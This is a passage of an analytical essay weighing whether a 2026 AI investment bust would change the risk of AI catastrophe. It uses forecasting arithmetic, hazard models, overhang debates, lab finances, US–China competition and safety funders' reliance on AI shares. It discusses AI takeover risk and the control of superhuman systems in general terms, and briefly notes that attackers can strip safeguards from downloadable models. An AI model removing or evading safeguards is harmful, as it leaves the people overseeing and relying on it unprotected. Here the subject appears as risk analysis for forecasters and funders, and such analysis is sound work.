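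Suppose an observer in 1974 thinks there is a 30 percent chance that dangerous AI arrives by 1994, a 50 percent chance that it arrives later, and a 20 percent chance that it never arrives. She reads the Lighthill and ALPAC reports, sees the funding disappear, and cuts the 30 percent to 3 percent. If the evidence concerns only the next twenty years, she should divide the other 27 points between "later" and "never" in the same 50 to 20 ratio as before. A less careful observer with the same starting beliefs takes the winter as proof that dangerous AI is impossible.

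| | Before the winter | She revises the dates | She decides it is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives by 1994 | 30% | 3% | 0% |
| Arrives later | 50% | 69% | 0% |
| Never arrives | 20% | 28% | 100% |
| Risk of catastrophe from arrivals by 1994 | 6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Total risk of catastrophe | 16% | 14.5% | 0% |

Her estimate of the risk over the next twenty years falls by nine-tenths, and events proved her right. In 1994 the best AI programs could read digits and play board games, and none was remotely capable of taking control of anything. Her estimate of total risk falls by only about a tenth. (If she thought that later AI would be safer, it would fall further.)

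The observer who decided that dangerous AI was impossible would have done equally well until 1994 and badly after that. By 2026 general-purpose programs, which Lighthill had described as seeming "as remote as ever", could translate, hold conversations and do many hours of skilled software work. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is still unknown, but a zero percent estimate is no longer defensible.

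She could have avoided the mistake with what she knew in 1974. Lighthill's evidence was about programs that searched through possibilities or followed human-written rules. The combinatorial explosion defeats a program that checks every possibility, but people play chess and understand speech without doing so, which shows that another method exists. Lighthill reported that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems in the twentieth century, and he considered anything beyond 2000 too uncertain to discuss. He did not claim to have shown that such systems were impossible. Victor Yngve, who led machine translation research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told ALPAC that his field's work served no useful purpose without human editing. He was also convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible one day, though he thought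 nobody could predict when.

A forecaster in December 2026 has no similar reason to lower her near-term estimate as much, because the best evidence suggests that current methods are improving faster. If progress stalled across the leading labs for several years, she could reasonably do what the careful observer did in 1974 and sharply cut her estimate of risk over the next decade or two, while cutting her estimate of total risk much less.

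## Whether later arrival would mean lower risk

The delay from a bust could range from almost nothing, if only share prices fall, to more than two years, if companies halve their spending for several years. The delay would lower total risk only if people used the time to make AI safer and the bust did not create new dangers that cancelled out their work.

### What people could do with more time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that AI has advanced further than interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. As Gan notes, he has also argued that slowing capability gains could give researchers another year or two to work on interpretability, testing and alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend).

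Lawmakers might gain even more from a delay, because they move so slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who needs a whole day to say hello. Labs could also use the time to protect their models and methods from theft. More than 1,000 employees of frontier labs have asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. A bust would give governments more time for that work, but it wouldn't ensure that the work gets done.

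How much the time is worth depends on how far safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. Gan's scenario shows why this matters. It begins with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Both numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range. The monthly hazard in the scenario is

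hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. State hazard comes from having a model in use, and step hazard from training a stronger one. At the rate Gan assumes, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard of every later model to 36 percent of what it would have been. If safety research achieves nothing, slower progress only exposes people to each generation of models for longer.

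Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout the period, but a bust could prevent that. The table shows the results of the same equations if compute grows more slowly from the start. Both risk columns begin at 75 percent, as in Gan's scenario.

| Growth of compute | Length of the period | Risk if safety research works as assumed | Risk if it achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
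| Doubles every 12 months | 22 months | 71% | 81% |
| Stops | 32 months | 63% | 91% |

If compute doubles every 12 months, the benefit and the harm cancel out when safety research is a little over 60 percent as productive as Gan assumes. The calculation is probably too favorable to a bust, because in Gan's model safety knowledge depends on the share of compute a lab gives to safety research. Under that assumption, a lab that lost a fifth of its chips but kept the same share would learn as fast as before, which seems unlikely.

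Extra time is also more useful at some points than others. *Cruxes for overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, suggests that it is most useful shortly before very dangerous models arrive, when researchers have stronger models to study and understand the problem better. Bostrom likewise finds that it would often be best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the hazard at full speed falls in the last three months.

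Nobody chooses when a bust happens, so the delay it causes may not come when it would help most. If dangerous AI is ten years away, two extra years now might produce little useful safety research. If it is two or three years away, a chip shortage shortly before it arrives could slow progress when a delay would be much more useful.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, doubts that safety researchers would use a pause well. In her essay *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), she points out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no general AI to experiment on and worked on theory, which she thinks achieved very little. She expects a pause would bring back those conditions. A reader replied that the failure of older theories does not show that newer methods will work, because training a model to behave agreeably may leave its goals unchanged.

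Belrose's worry applies less to a bust than to a pause, because in a bust researchers would keep the models they already have and the labs would go on producing better ones, though more slowly. The extra time could still go to waste if researchers lost their salaries or access to chips.

### The dispute over overhangs

Even if people use the time well, AI could advance very quickly once investors return. People have discussed this worry, called an overhang, mostly in debates about pausing AI on purpose. Suppose governments banned larger training runs for five years while chips and methods kept improving. When the ban ended, a lab could combine five years of improvements in a single model. Belrose considers such jumps especially dangerous because developers would have little time to observe and correct one system before a much stronger one appeared.

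AI Impacts describes two extremes. Labs might catch up with where they would have been without the interruption, or they might resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the interruption. It expects an outcome between the two. A lab learns from each training run how to do the next one, so if it skipped several model sizes, it would miss some of what those runs would have taught it.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Against argument from overhang risk* illustrated how large the jump could be by imagining a three-year pause during which Nvidia released three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. The same money would then buy 64 times as much compute. If methods also improved 64-fold and companies became willing to spend eight times as much, the largest training run would grow about 32,000-fold.

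The post itself argues that AI is unlikely to catch up so quickly after a pause, because nearly every input to AI progress responds to demand. If labs bought fewer chips, chipmakers would spend less on better designs and new factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Another commenter objected that pausing only the largest training runs would leave most of that demand in place, since companies would still need chips to serve customers.

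The figure of 32,000 is much too high for a bust in any case. At the rate of chip improvement Epoch AI estimates, the same money would buy only 2.2 times as much compute after three years. If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, better methods would multiply that by 23, giving a lab with an unchanged budget about 50 times as much effective compute. If training compute normally quadruples each year and methods improve at the same rate, a lab would ordinarily make that gain in about 19 months.

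Even a 50-fold increase would require the lab to leave every new method unused for three years. A strict ban might have that effect, but in a bust the lab would put its improvements into each new model, so most of the gain from methods would arrive gradually. If only the gain from cheaper chips had built up, and investors then quadrupled the lab's training budget, the lab could train with about nine times as much compute, equivalent to about 11 months of ordinary progress. That jump would be noticeable but would not span several generations of models.

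There are few historical examples of overhangs. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest match was the land speed record, which stopped improving in 1939, when the war took up industrial capacity. During the pause, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite return to the earlier trend.

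Part of AI Impacts' explanation applies even better to a bust than to a ban. New technologies depend on enthusiasm, which attracts investors and talented people. Investors can return quickly, but people who have changed careers take longer. AI companies also buy a large share of the world's advanced chips, so chips would improve more slowly without their money. But makers of record-breaking cars bought almost none of the world's jet engines, so engine development did not depend on them.

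But one of AI Impacts' reasons does not apply to an investment bust. It argues that governments rarely lift a ban completely, so an industry seldom gets the sudden release that an overhang needs. No law keeps investors away after a bust, and they could return within months of an impressive new model. AI Impacts itself notes that a rapid increase in funding could let labs scale up quickly.

A similar problem arises with David Manheim's reply to Belrose in the 2023 debate. Manheim agreed that stopping temporarily and then removing all limits would make a sudden takeoff more likely, but said that nobody was proposing this. The pause he wanted would lead to permanent rules about which systems companies may build. A bust would come with no such plan, so unless governments passed those rules while progress was slow, companies would face the same limits after the bust as before it.

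Some people once took the overhang argument further and wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, so that the best models would always need most of the world's computing hardware and could never improve suddenly. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains this view but calls a race suicidal because researchers are too far from solving alignment.

In at least one model, fast catch-up lowers risk. In Gan's scenario, a lab that pauses for 12 months at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if it learns nothing about safety. Its compute keeps growing during the pause, so it later spends fewer months at each dangerous level of capability. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the lab waits with a more dangerous model. Gan assumes that a given gain in capability is no more dangerous when it happens quickly, which people who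 worry about overhangs would dispute. A bust that stopped compute from growing would remove the benefit of an early pause, because the lab would move no faster afterwards.

How quickly a lab could use up an overhang also depends on whether it lacks chips or buildings. Chips are much quicker to add, so a recovery that began with half-empty data centers would be faster than one that began with canceled construction projects. The evidence better supports expecting a period of fast growth after a short bust, perhaps worth a year of progress, than a sudden leap to superintelligence.

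A different version of the worry is that the bust itself could lead researchers toward a new and less familiar kind of AI. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a forum discussion, includes the suggestion that falling compute prices would give the remaining research teams cheap chips for at least three years. Those teams might look for such an AI if they had concluded that larger versions of today's models were a dead end. This is conjecture, and it fits a bust caused by disappointing technology better than it fits the events of late 2026, when the leading models were still improving.

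### Labs short of money

A lab in financial trouble might cut its safety staff, test its models less or release them too early. This is hard to verify because no frontier lab has been through a long funding shortage. But the telecoms industry cut its research after 2000, which suggests that companies under financial pressure give up work that does not pay off soon.

Safety research may use too little of a lab's compute to be worth cutting. Gan assumes that safety research takes 5 percent of a lab's compute and capability research takes 50 percent. If the lab moved all of its safety compute to capability research, progress would speed up by only about 5 percent. The lab would lose half of its safety learning, since Gan assumes that the other half needs no dedicated compute. Halving the compute for safety would slow safety learning by about 15 percent, so the lab would need about 17 percent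 more time to learn the same amount. On these assumptions, a bust that delayed dangerous AI by two years could easily make up for a moderate cut in safety research.

Early release is a more serious concern, because a lab that badly needs revenue might shorten its tests by a month to start earning sooner. OpenAI's sales stalled after customers disliked GPT-6.2, so it has a strong reason to replace that model quickly. But it also has enough cash for nearly three years at its current rate of spending, and releasing a model that causes a public disaster would probably make it harder to raise more.

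Labs were already in a hurry when money was plentiful. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow on their own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. This is good evidence that competition pressures labs even without a financial crisis, so a forecaster should not attribute all of that pressure to a bust.

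Gwynne Dyer, a columnist for the Cyprus Mail, argues that AI companies cannot slow down because they have borrowed so much to win the race. If that is right, a bust in which lenders stopped financing growth would remove one reason to hurry. But the labs would still have to repay their existing debts, and they might do so by selling their most capable models as widely as possible. Companies that expect slower growth and have little debt are more likely to take their time.

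A bust could also change who has influence inside a lab. mhdempsey argues in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* that labs now have to please the researchers who build their models, but that stock market listings and competition will make them answer to shareholders instead. Researchers who can easily find another job can threaten to leave over safety, and mass layoffs would weaken that threat. Anthropic has been listed only since November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether its shareholders have changed how it behaves.

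### Fewer companies and a larger role for the state

A bust would probably leave fewer companies in control of AI, as the richest bought up the assets of those that failed. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University thinks a glut of cheap three-year-old chips would not let newcomers challenge the largest companies, because those companies could afford to run the latest hardware. Newcomers did better after the dot-com crash, when they could buy fiber that lasted for decades.

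There is good evidence that a bust would favor the richest companies, but whether this would make AI safer is conjecture. Fewer competitors might mean a slower race. A lab with a long lead could spend an extra six months on testing without being overtaken, and a government would have fewer companies to inspect. Agreements also tend to be easier to reach when few parties have to join. But two equally strong labs could race as hard as five, and consolidation would give a few executives a great deal of power.

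Governments might step in before many companies failed. Andrew Odlyzko, a historian of financial manias, told the Bulletin that the Federal Reserve would probably respond to a crash by injecting huge amounts of cash into the financial system, as it did after 2008. That would help banks and shareholders first. It could also make borrowing cheap again, which would end a financing squeeze sooner, shorten the delay and make a rapid recovery more likely.

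The US government could go further and take control of AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines this scenario and recommends that the project keep checking whether it can control systems more intelligent than people, stay able to change course if it cannot, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. It also recommends requiring staff to report important information to decision makers. A planned project with these features could be safer than several competing companies. There is less reason to expect these features if the government takes over a bankrupt lab in a hurry, mainly to keep its technology from foreign buyers.

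Military customers are a more likely source of money than outright nationalization. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that AI companies would turn from consumers to defense and security contracts. The Pentagon had already given contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. More military work could improve protection against theft. It could also put AI in charge of weapons and increase secrecy, making it harder for outside researchers to find dangerous faults.

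Belrose objected to an enforced global pause mainly because it would require a government that could become a permanent tyranny. She put the chance of that at 30 to 40 percent if such a pause succeeded, and the risk from alignment failures at only 1 to 2 percent. A bust slows AI without enforcement, so her objection does not apply to the slowdown itself, though it would apply if a state used the crisis to take sole control of the most capable systems.

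### The American lead over China

Chatham House expects a bust to benefit China in the long run. American companies would lay off skilled staff and raise prices. Chinese developers, which have both state and private funding and focus on cheaper open models, would gain customers in the markets the Americans had left. Countries that built their public services on Chinese AI would find it expensive to switch.

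Chatham House calls this "only one hypothetical future". Its argument also relies partly on the outdated claim that language models are reaching a plateau. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute gives a sounder reason to think China would suffer less. She told the Bulletin that Chinese investment focuses more on using AI in factories, logistics and public services than on frontier models for their own sake.

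A larger share of the market for cheap models would not by itself give China the most capable ones. Chinese companies owned only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Rival states probably still have enough hardware for current work on algorithms, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which estimates how many known innovations researchers could have discovered under various limits on compute. But a method discovered on a few chips may need many more to produce a frontier model.

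If the lead did shrink, American labs and officials would find it harder to justify holding back a dangerous model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) estimates how quickly a follower could catch up. In its example, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to learn from the leader as the gap closed.

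A bust would slow the leading labs without stopping them. Gan's starting values imply that the follower's own research is about a ninth as fast as the leader's full-speed progress. On those values, the leader could slow to half speed and stay ahead for some time. The follower would slow down too, since it would have fewer advances to copy. But Gan finds that a slower leader would have less time before the follower caught up if it later had to stop, and that a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

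Slowing only the leader can raise global risk. In Gan's example, the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. Some rules that slow the leader late in the period lower its own chance of causing a catastrophe, but global risk rises because the follower catches up and its systems are very capable and less safe. A bust that hit only American labs at that stage could have the same effect. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows whether Chinese labs are half as good at safety research.

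### Politics after a crash

A crash could make it easier to pass safety laws. The forum post *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* imagines a period in which the public has turned against AI and politicians have stopped listening to AI executives because the industry no longer pays for campaigns. Companies with less money would have less to spend on lobbying, but the rest is hypothetical. In November 2026, before the worst week of the sell-off, voters elected a Congress that promised tighter regulation, so that result did not require a bust.

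Politicians might draw other conclusions from a crash. Some would want to revive the industry, and Chatham House expects the US to keep putting innovation before regulation. Others might decide that AI had been mostly hype and no longer needed rules. Odlyzko thinks another bailout of the wealthy could increase polarization and lead to populist movements, which might demand strict limits on AI companies or leave Congress unable to pass anything.

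International agreements are harder still. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats their feasibility and desirability in practice as the hard questions about slowing AI. Yet if countries did reach an agreement, slower growth in compute could make it last longer. In Gan's example, two countries agree to pause, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. Advancing quickly in secret becomes easier each month, and after about 19 months neither country can afford enough monitoring to prevent it. If compute doubled every 12 months instead, the agreement would last about twice as long on the same assumptions.

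### A worked estimate

These effects can easily cancel the benefit of a delay. Suppose a forecaster thinks that dangerous AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives before 2030 and a 12 percent chance if it arrives later. Before the bust, she gives it a 60 percent chance of arriving early and a 40 percent chance of arriving later. Her estimate of total risk is

0.60 × 20% + 0.40 × 12% = 16.8%

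The bust lowers the chance of early arrival to 40 percent. If conditions stay the same, total risk becomes

0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 12% = 15.2%

If the bust also makes conditions worse, so that both chances of catastrophe rise by two percentage points, total risk is

0.40 × 22% + 0.60 × 14% = 17.2%

The bust would then have raised total risk slightly, even though it delayed AI.

| | Risk from arrivals before 2030 | Risk from later arrivals | Total risk |
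|---|---|---|---|
| No bust | 12.0% | 4.8% | 16.8% |
| Bust, same conditions | 8.0% | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| Bust, conditions two points worse | 8.8% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Bust, conditions two points better | 7.2% | 6.0% | 13.2% |
| Bust, delayed systems only half as much safer | 8.0% | 8.0% | 16.0% |

If conditions stay the same, risk from arrivals before 2030 falls by a third, while total risk falls by less than a tenth. If conditions worsen, the risk from early arrivals still falls, from 12 to 8.8 percent, but total risk rises. Someone who looks only at the next few years could therefore wrongly conclude that a bust had made the world much safer.

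The benefit of the delay is the change in the chance of early arrival multiplied by the difference between the two conditional risks. Here that is 20 percentage points times 8 percentage points, or 1.6 points. If worse conditions add more than 1.6 points to both conditional risks, they outweigh this benefit. None of the evidence on overhangs, lab finances or China is precise enough for a forecaster to determine whether the true change is plus two points, minus two points or zero.

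The last row of the table assumes a short delay. An AI system delayed from late 2029 to early 2031 benefits from less safety research than one that was always going to arrive in 2040. If the delayed systems carry a 16 percent risk rather than 12 percent, the benefit shrinks to 0.8 percentage points, and a smaller worsening of conditions would cancel it. The benefit would be larger if a bust prevented some systems from ever arriving.

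The calculation covers only systems that have yet to arrive. Models already in use can do harm without any new investment. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers who control a downloadable model can remove its safeguards. If the forecaster puts the risk from existing systems at half a percentage point, she should add about that much to every row of the table, with or without a bust.

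## How safety funders and advocates should respond

People who fund or campaign for AI safety will have to decide how to respond to a bust without knowing whether it will raise or lower total risk. A bust would also threaten their funding, much of which comes from people who own shares in AI companies. Many funders and advocates earned their standing with governments by predicting fast progress, and a crash would seem to prove them wrong.

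### Planning for a fall in donations

Benjamin Todd warned people in AI safety about this in 2024. He estimated from stock option prices that Nvidia had about a 15 percent chance of losing more than half its value within a year, though a commenter thought the same prices implied closer to 5 percent. Todd thought a small disappointment could set off a crash, perhaps just AI revenue failing to double in a year.

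He wrote that a 50 percent fall in AI shares might lengthen his timelines by a couple of years but would barely change his view of how much money and effort should go to AI safety. The worked estimate in the last section supports his view. If the forecaster there set her safety budget in proportion to total risk, she would cut it by about a tenth after a bust that only delayed AI.

Todd worried more about the donors, who could lose half their capital because AI shares would probably crash at the same time as other shares and cryptocurrencies. He expected the resulting funding shortage to be milder than the one in 2023, which followed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. But canceled projects would still hurt morale, which could lead to public quarrels and bad press. He advised every safety organization to plan for a crash.

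Suppose an organization spends $10 million a year, $8 million of which comes from people who hold AI shares. If those donors halve their gifts, its income falls to $6 million a year. To keep all its staff for two years while it looks for other donors, it needs $8 million in reserve.

The weakest part of Todd's argument is his estimate of a couple of years. He reasoned that a crash might leave companies with less to invest, and that it might show that investors expect AI to spread more slowly. Neither reason applies if higher interest rates cause the crash and companies keep buying chips. Todd did say that the second reason depends on the cause of the crash, so his estimate is best read as an average over many possible crashes.

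### Who holds AI shares

Safety funders depend far more on AI shares now than when Todd wrote. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report reprinted by KSL. In 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally, but the value of the stake still depends on Anthropic.

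Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic has also given 5 percent of its shares, nearly 850 million, to a new Public Benefit Fund. The table shows how the value of both holdings changed over a few weeks of trading.

| Share price | Founders' pledges | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00, the listing price | $112 billion | $71 billion |
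| $115.10, the high on November 19 | $155 billion | $98 billion |
| $73.85, the low on November 25 | $100 billion | $63 billion |
| $126.00, the close on December 4 | $170 billion | $107 billion |

The founders' pledges lost about $56 billion on paper in six days, seven times what Coefficient Giving has ever directed. They then gained $70 billion in nine days. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* described a six-session rally that reversed the losses.

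Little of this money has reached a charity. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders' promises are voluntary and revocable, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company will add about $53 billion in matching funds. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that groups connected with effective altruism and AI safety will receive much of the employees' money. But global health and animal welfare groups are also hoping for it, and the Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

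The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about 26 percent of OpenAI. AI Coachella Valley (2026) estimated that the stake was worth roughly $220 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* reported in August that effective altruism's biggest donors also hold AI-linked shares.

The director of an animal welfare charity told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But having many donors offers little protection if they all hold Anthropic shares, because they would all lose money if those shares fell. Their wealth also depends more on one company than on AI in general. When chipmakers' shares fell about 8 percent on December 4, Anthropic's rose 4.1 percent, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). A chip crash could therefore leave most of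 this money intact, and a serious accident at Anthropic could destroy much of it while other AI shares held up.

Anthropic's finances are not especially safe either. It had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter and a net loss of $23.3 billion. It has committed to buying about $895 billion of computing capacity, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

Before the sell-off, funders were preparing for more money. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in July that the organization might grow a lot and wanted to spend faster. Charities were still preparing to expand when Anthropic went public in November, though they did not expect the money immediately.

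The expected windfall also affects when smaller donors should give. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, reasoned in December 2025 that if a lot of money is coming to a cause next year, a dollar given now is worth more than one given later. But if a crash made the windfall much smaller, donors who had given everything early would have nothing left to give when charities most needed money.

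### Mission hedging

Some donors hold AI shares as a form of mission hedging, which means investing so that they have more money when their cause needs more. If AI progresses quickly, safety work becomes more urgent and AI shares will probably have risen, so a funder who owns them has more to spend. If progress is slow, the funder has less to spend but also needs less.

Suppose a funder has $100 million and thinks that a dollar does three times as much good if progress is fast. She can buy bonds, which keep their value, or AI shares, which will be worth either $160 million or $60 million.

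| World | Chance | Good done per dollar | Bonds | AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, shares rise | 40% | 3 | $100 million | $160 million |
| Fast progress, shares fall | 20% | 3 | $100 million | $60 million |
| Slow progress, shares fall | 40% | 1 | $100 million | $60 million |

Both investments are worth $100 million on average. If we multiply the money in each world by the good a dollar does there and by the chance of that world, then add the results, we get 220 for bonds and 252 for shares. Holding the shares as a hedge therefore lets her do about 15 percent more good on average.

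But in the middle row she has 40 percent less than the bonds would have given her, at a time when each dollar matters most. Holders of chipmakers' shares were in a similar position in November 2026, when prices crashed while METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. The hedge can do harm if fast progress tends to push prices down, for example by frightening governments into strict regulation. If shares rose in a third of the fast worlds and half of the slow ones, the total for shares would be 212, less than for bonds.

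A commenter on Todd's post questioned the assumption that money does more good when progress is fast. Someone who thinks alignment is too hard to solve in a few years might want money mainly if a crash gives researchers more time. If a dollar does three times as much good when progress is slow, the same table gives 180 for bonds and 148 for AI shares, so she should avoid AI shares or even bet against them.

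Critics also object that AI shares give safety donors a conflict of interest. One compared such donors to climate campaigners who invest in oil companies. A donor with AI shares might find reasons to oppose a pause, or to support only safety rules that cost the companies little. Another commenter suggested holding the shares in a charitable fund, so that donors could not spend the proceeds on themselves. The first critic replied that most donors would love to give away a billion dollars, so even a charitable fund would bias them towards letting the companies grow.

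Fortune (2026) relays a report that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted he would not be happy. Safety groups that expect gifts of Anthropic shares have a similar conflict of interest, since they may have to say publicly that Anthropic should stop.

Todd felt uneasy about the conflict but thought selling would cost too much. He reasoned that AI companies made up about 5 percent of the stock market and could make up more than half if AI transformed the economy. AI shares would then do about ten times as well as an index fund, so a donor who held the index would end up with 90 percent less money than one who held AI shares.

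The cost is much lower now. Krugman counted almost half of the S&P 500's value as AI-related in the autumn of 2026. If that share rises from 50 to 90 percent, AI companies will do only 1.8 times as well as the index, and an index investor will end up with 44 percent less than someone who held only AI companies. Krugman probably counted more companies than Todd did, but an index fund clearly holds a lot of AI stock already. A funder can therefore get much of the hedge from an index fund, with a weaker conflict of interest and less risk from any one company.

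### A crash as an opening for restrictions

Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns for restrictions on AI companies, thinks advocates should prepare to use a crash. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, he and his co-authors expect executives to be short of money, distracted and politically weak, while journalists and the public turn against them. Ellen has proposed using such a moment to enforce existing laws and pass new ones, including limits on compute and on collecting training data, worker protections, and product liability.

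He and his co-authors think that working inside labs and governments will be useless after a crash, for four reasons.

- It was already failing in 2025. OpenAI had closed its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, and the US government was dismantling its AI Safety Institute.
- People will ridicule warnings about powerful AI when the companies building it are losing money.
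- Lasting reform needs agreement among civic groups that often oppose one another, and AI safety has few people who know how to bring them together.
- Success may require civil disobedience, which most people in AI safety have no training in and may not want to be associated with.

They therefore want funders to pay for a separate movement, led by experienced organizers from outside AI safety. They prefer to campaign during a crash because the usual alternative is to wait for an AI accident bad enough to shock governments. By then, AI might already be very capable, and many people might have died.

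In comments on *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* and related posts, Ellen also estimated the chance that AI investment and AI share prices would both fall sharply and stay down for at least three months.

| Approximate date | Chance of a crash by August 2029 | Main reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 80% or more | Huge spending and little revenue |
| Autumn 2024 | 90% or more | |
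| After the US election in November 2024 | 80% | The incoming administration's ties to technology investors |
| Around the end of 2024 | 40% | He had underestimated those investors' influence |
| Early 2025 | 50%, then 60% | Canceled data centers and disappointing OpenAI models |
| March 17, 2025 | 70% | Two hours of listing factors for and against |

His estimate fell from 90 to 40 percent and then rose to 70, within about seven months. Someone deciding whether to fund a movement around a crash should treat these swings as a sign of how uncertain the forecast is. By December 2026 chipmakers' share prices had crashed but AI investment had not fallen, so the crash Ellen forecast had not yet happened.

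Ellen also made a bet with another forum user, Marcus, who thought that AI products had found customers willing to keep paying. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Ellen said he expected a crash mainly in investment and thought subscription revenue might hold up. He treated the bet as a hedge and planned to give the $25,000, if he won, to organizers who would act against the weakened companies. He later lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to one in four and then one in eight, because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving.

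The main problem with Ellen's plan is that a crash may not weaken the companies that matter. Commenters pointed out that Google has enormous profits, that Microsoft or Amazon could rescue a failing lab, and that researchers who lose their jobs will continue their work elsewhere. One commenter concluded that the movement should make friends with other critics of AI but keep lobbying governments and working with the companies. Ellen replied that if OpenAI or Anthropic failed, investors would probably lose confidence in the other labs too.

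Ellen concedes that by then the public would doubt that AGI is possible, so laws aimed at the most dangerous systems would be harder to pass. Copyright claims and worker protections might slow AI companies, but they would not stop a rich lab from training a dangerous model. Compute limits could stop it, but they need support from people who believe such a model is possible.

Events since he wrote also count against his view that the inside approach has failed. METR got its evidence of faster progress by spending 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has since started working with its own evaluators, whom Zvi Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded". The November elections showed that outside pressure did not depend on a crash. On the day Anthropic listed, as its shares rose, Mowshowitz told his newsletter's readers about a protest at the company. Funders can support organizers like Ellen's without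 giving up on the people inside the companies.

### Advocates' credibility

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks a crash would do more damage to the policy debate than to the technology. In *Bubble Politics*, written soon after GPT-5 appeared in 2025, he argues that investors have bet on incompatible futures. Some expect a few countries to run AI for the whole world, and others expect every country to build its own data centers, so some bets must fail even if AI succeeds. The losses could then frighten politicians, whose support the industry needs for power, permits and contracts.

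Leicht expects the large labs to keep making progress through a bust, because they already have commitments for most of the compute they need. A bust is a greater danger to the experts who advise governments. Most of them became influential by being right that AI would advance faster than people expected, and they often used investment figures to support their case. If those figures collapse, officials who remember that argument will stop trusting them.

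He also expects the crash to change which policies are popular. Policies that promote AI, such as faster permits for data centers, would become harder for politicians to defend. Policies aimed at catastrophic risk would lose support because they often depend on a belief that AI will progress very fast. Populists would find it easier to dismiss every serious claim about AI and push through crude rules.

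He advises doing nothing. He thinks it is too late for experts to qualify their old predictions, because skeptics will use every qualification as proof that the bubble is bursting. He says anyone whose message depended on fast growth should go "into hiding a little bit" after a crash and come back when the debate picks up. An expert who insists that she predicted progress in models rather than share prices may be right, but repeating this will only remind people of her old claims.

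Todd gave nearly the opposite advice in 2024, although both men feared that a crash would make safety advocates look like alarmists. He thought it would help to have said publicly that AI shares could crash, and he wanted to be more careful not to exaggerate what AI would soon do. These precautions take little effort, but they do little for the credibility of an adviser who first mentions the risk after prices have fallen.

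In November 2026, share prices were falling while the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. An adviser who stayed quiet until the market recovered might have missed the period when governments most needed to hear about METR's evidence. Mowshowitz instead wrote on November 19 that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, and added, "We also might not." Advocates who state their uncertainty that plainly have less to retract if progress turns out to be slow.

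Leicht's advice makes more sense for public arguments about old predictions. He also thinks a crash could have one benefit, because officials might stop judging AI by the products on sale. Some of the greatest dangers could come from models that labs use internally and have not released.

### Re-examining beliefs about AGI

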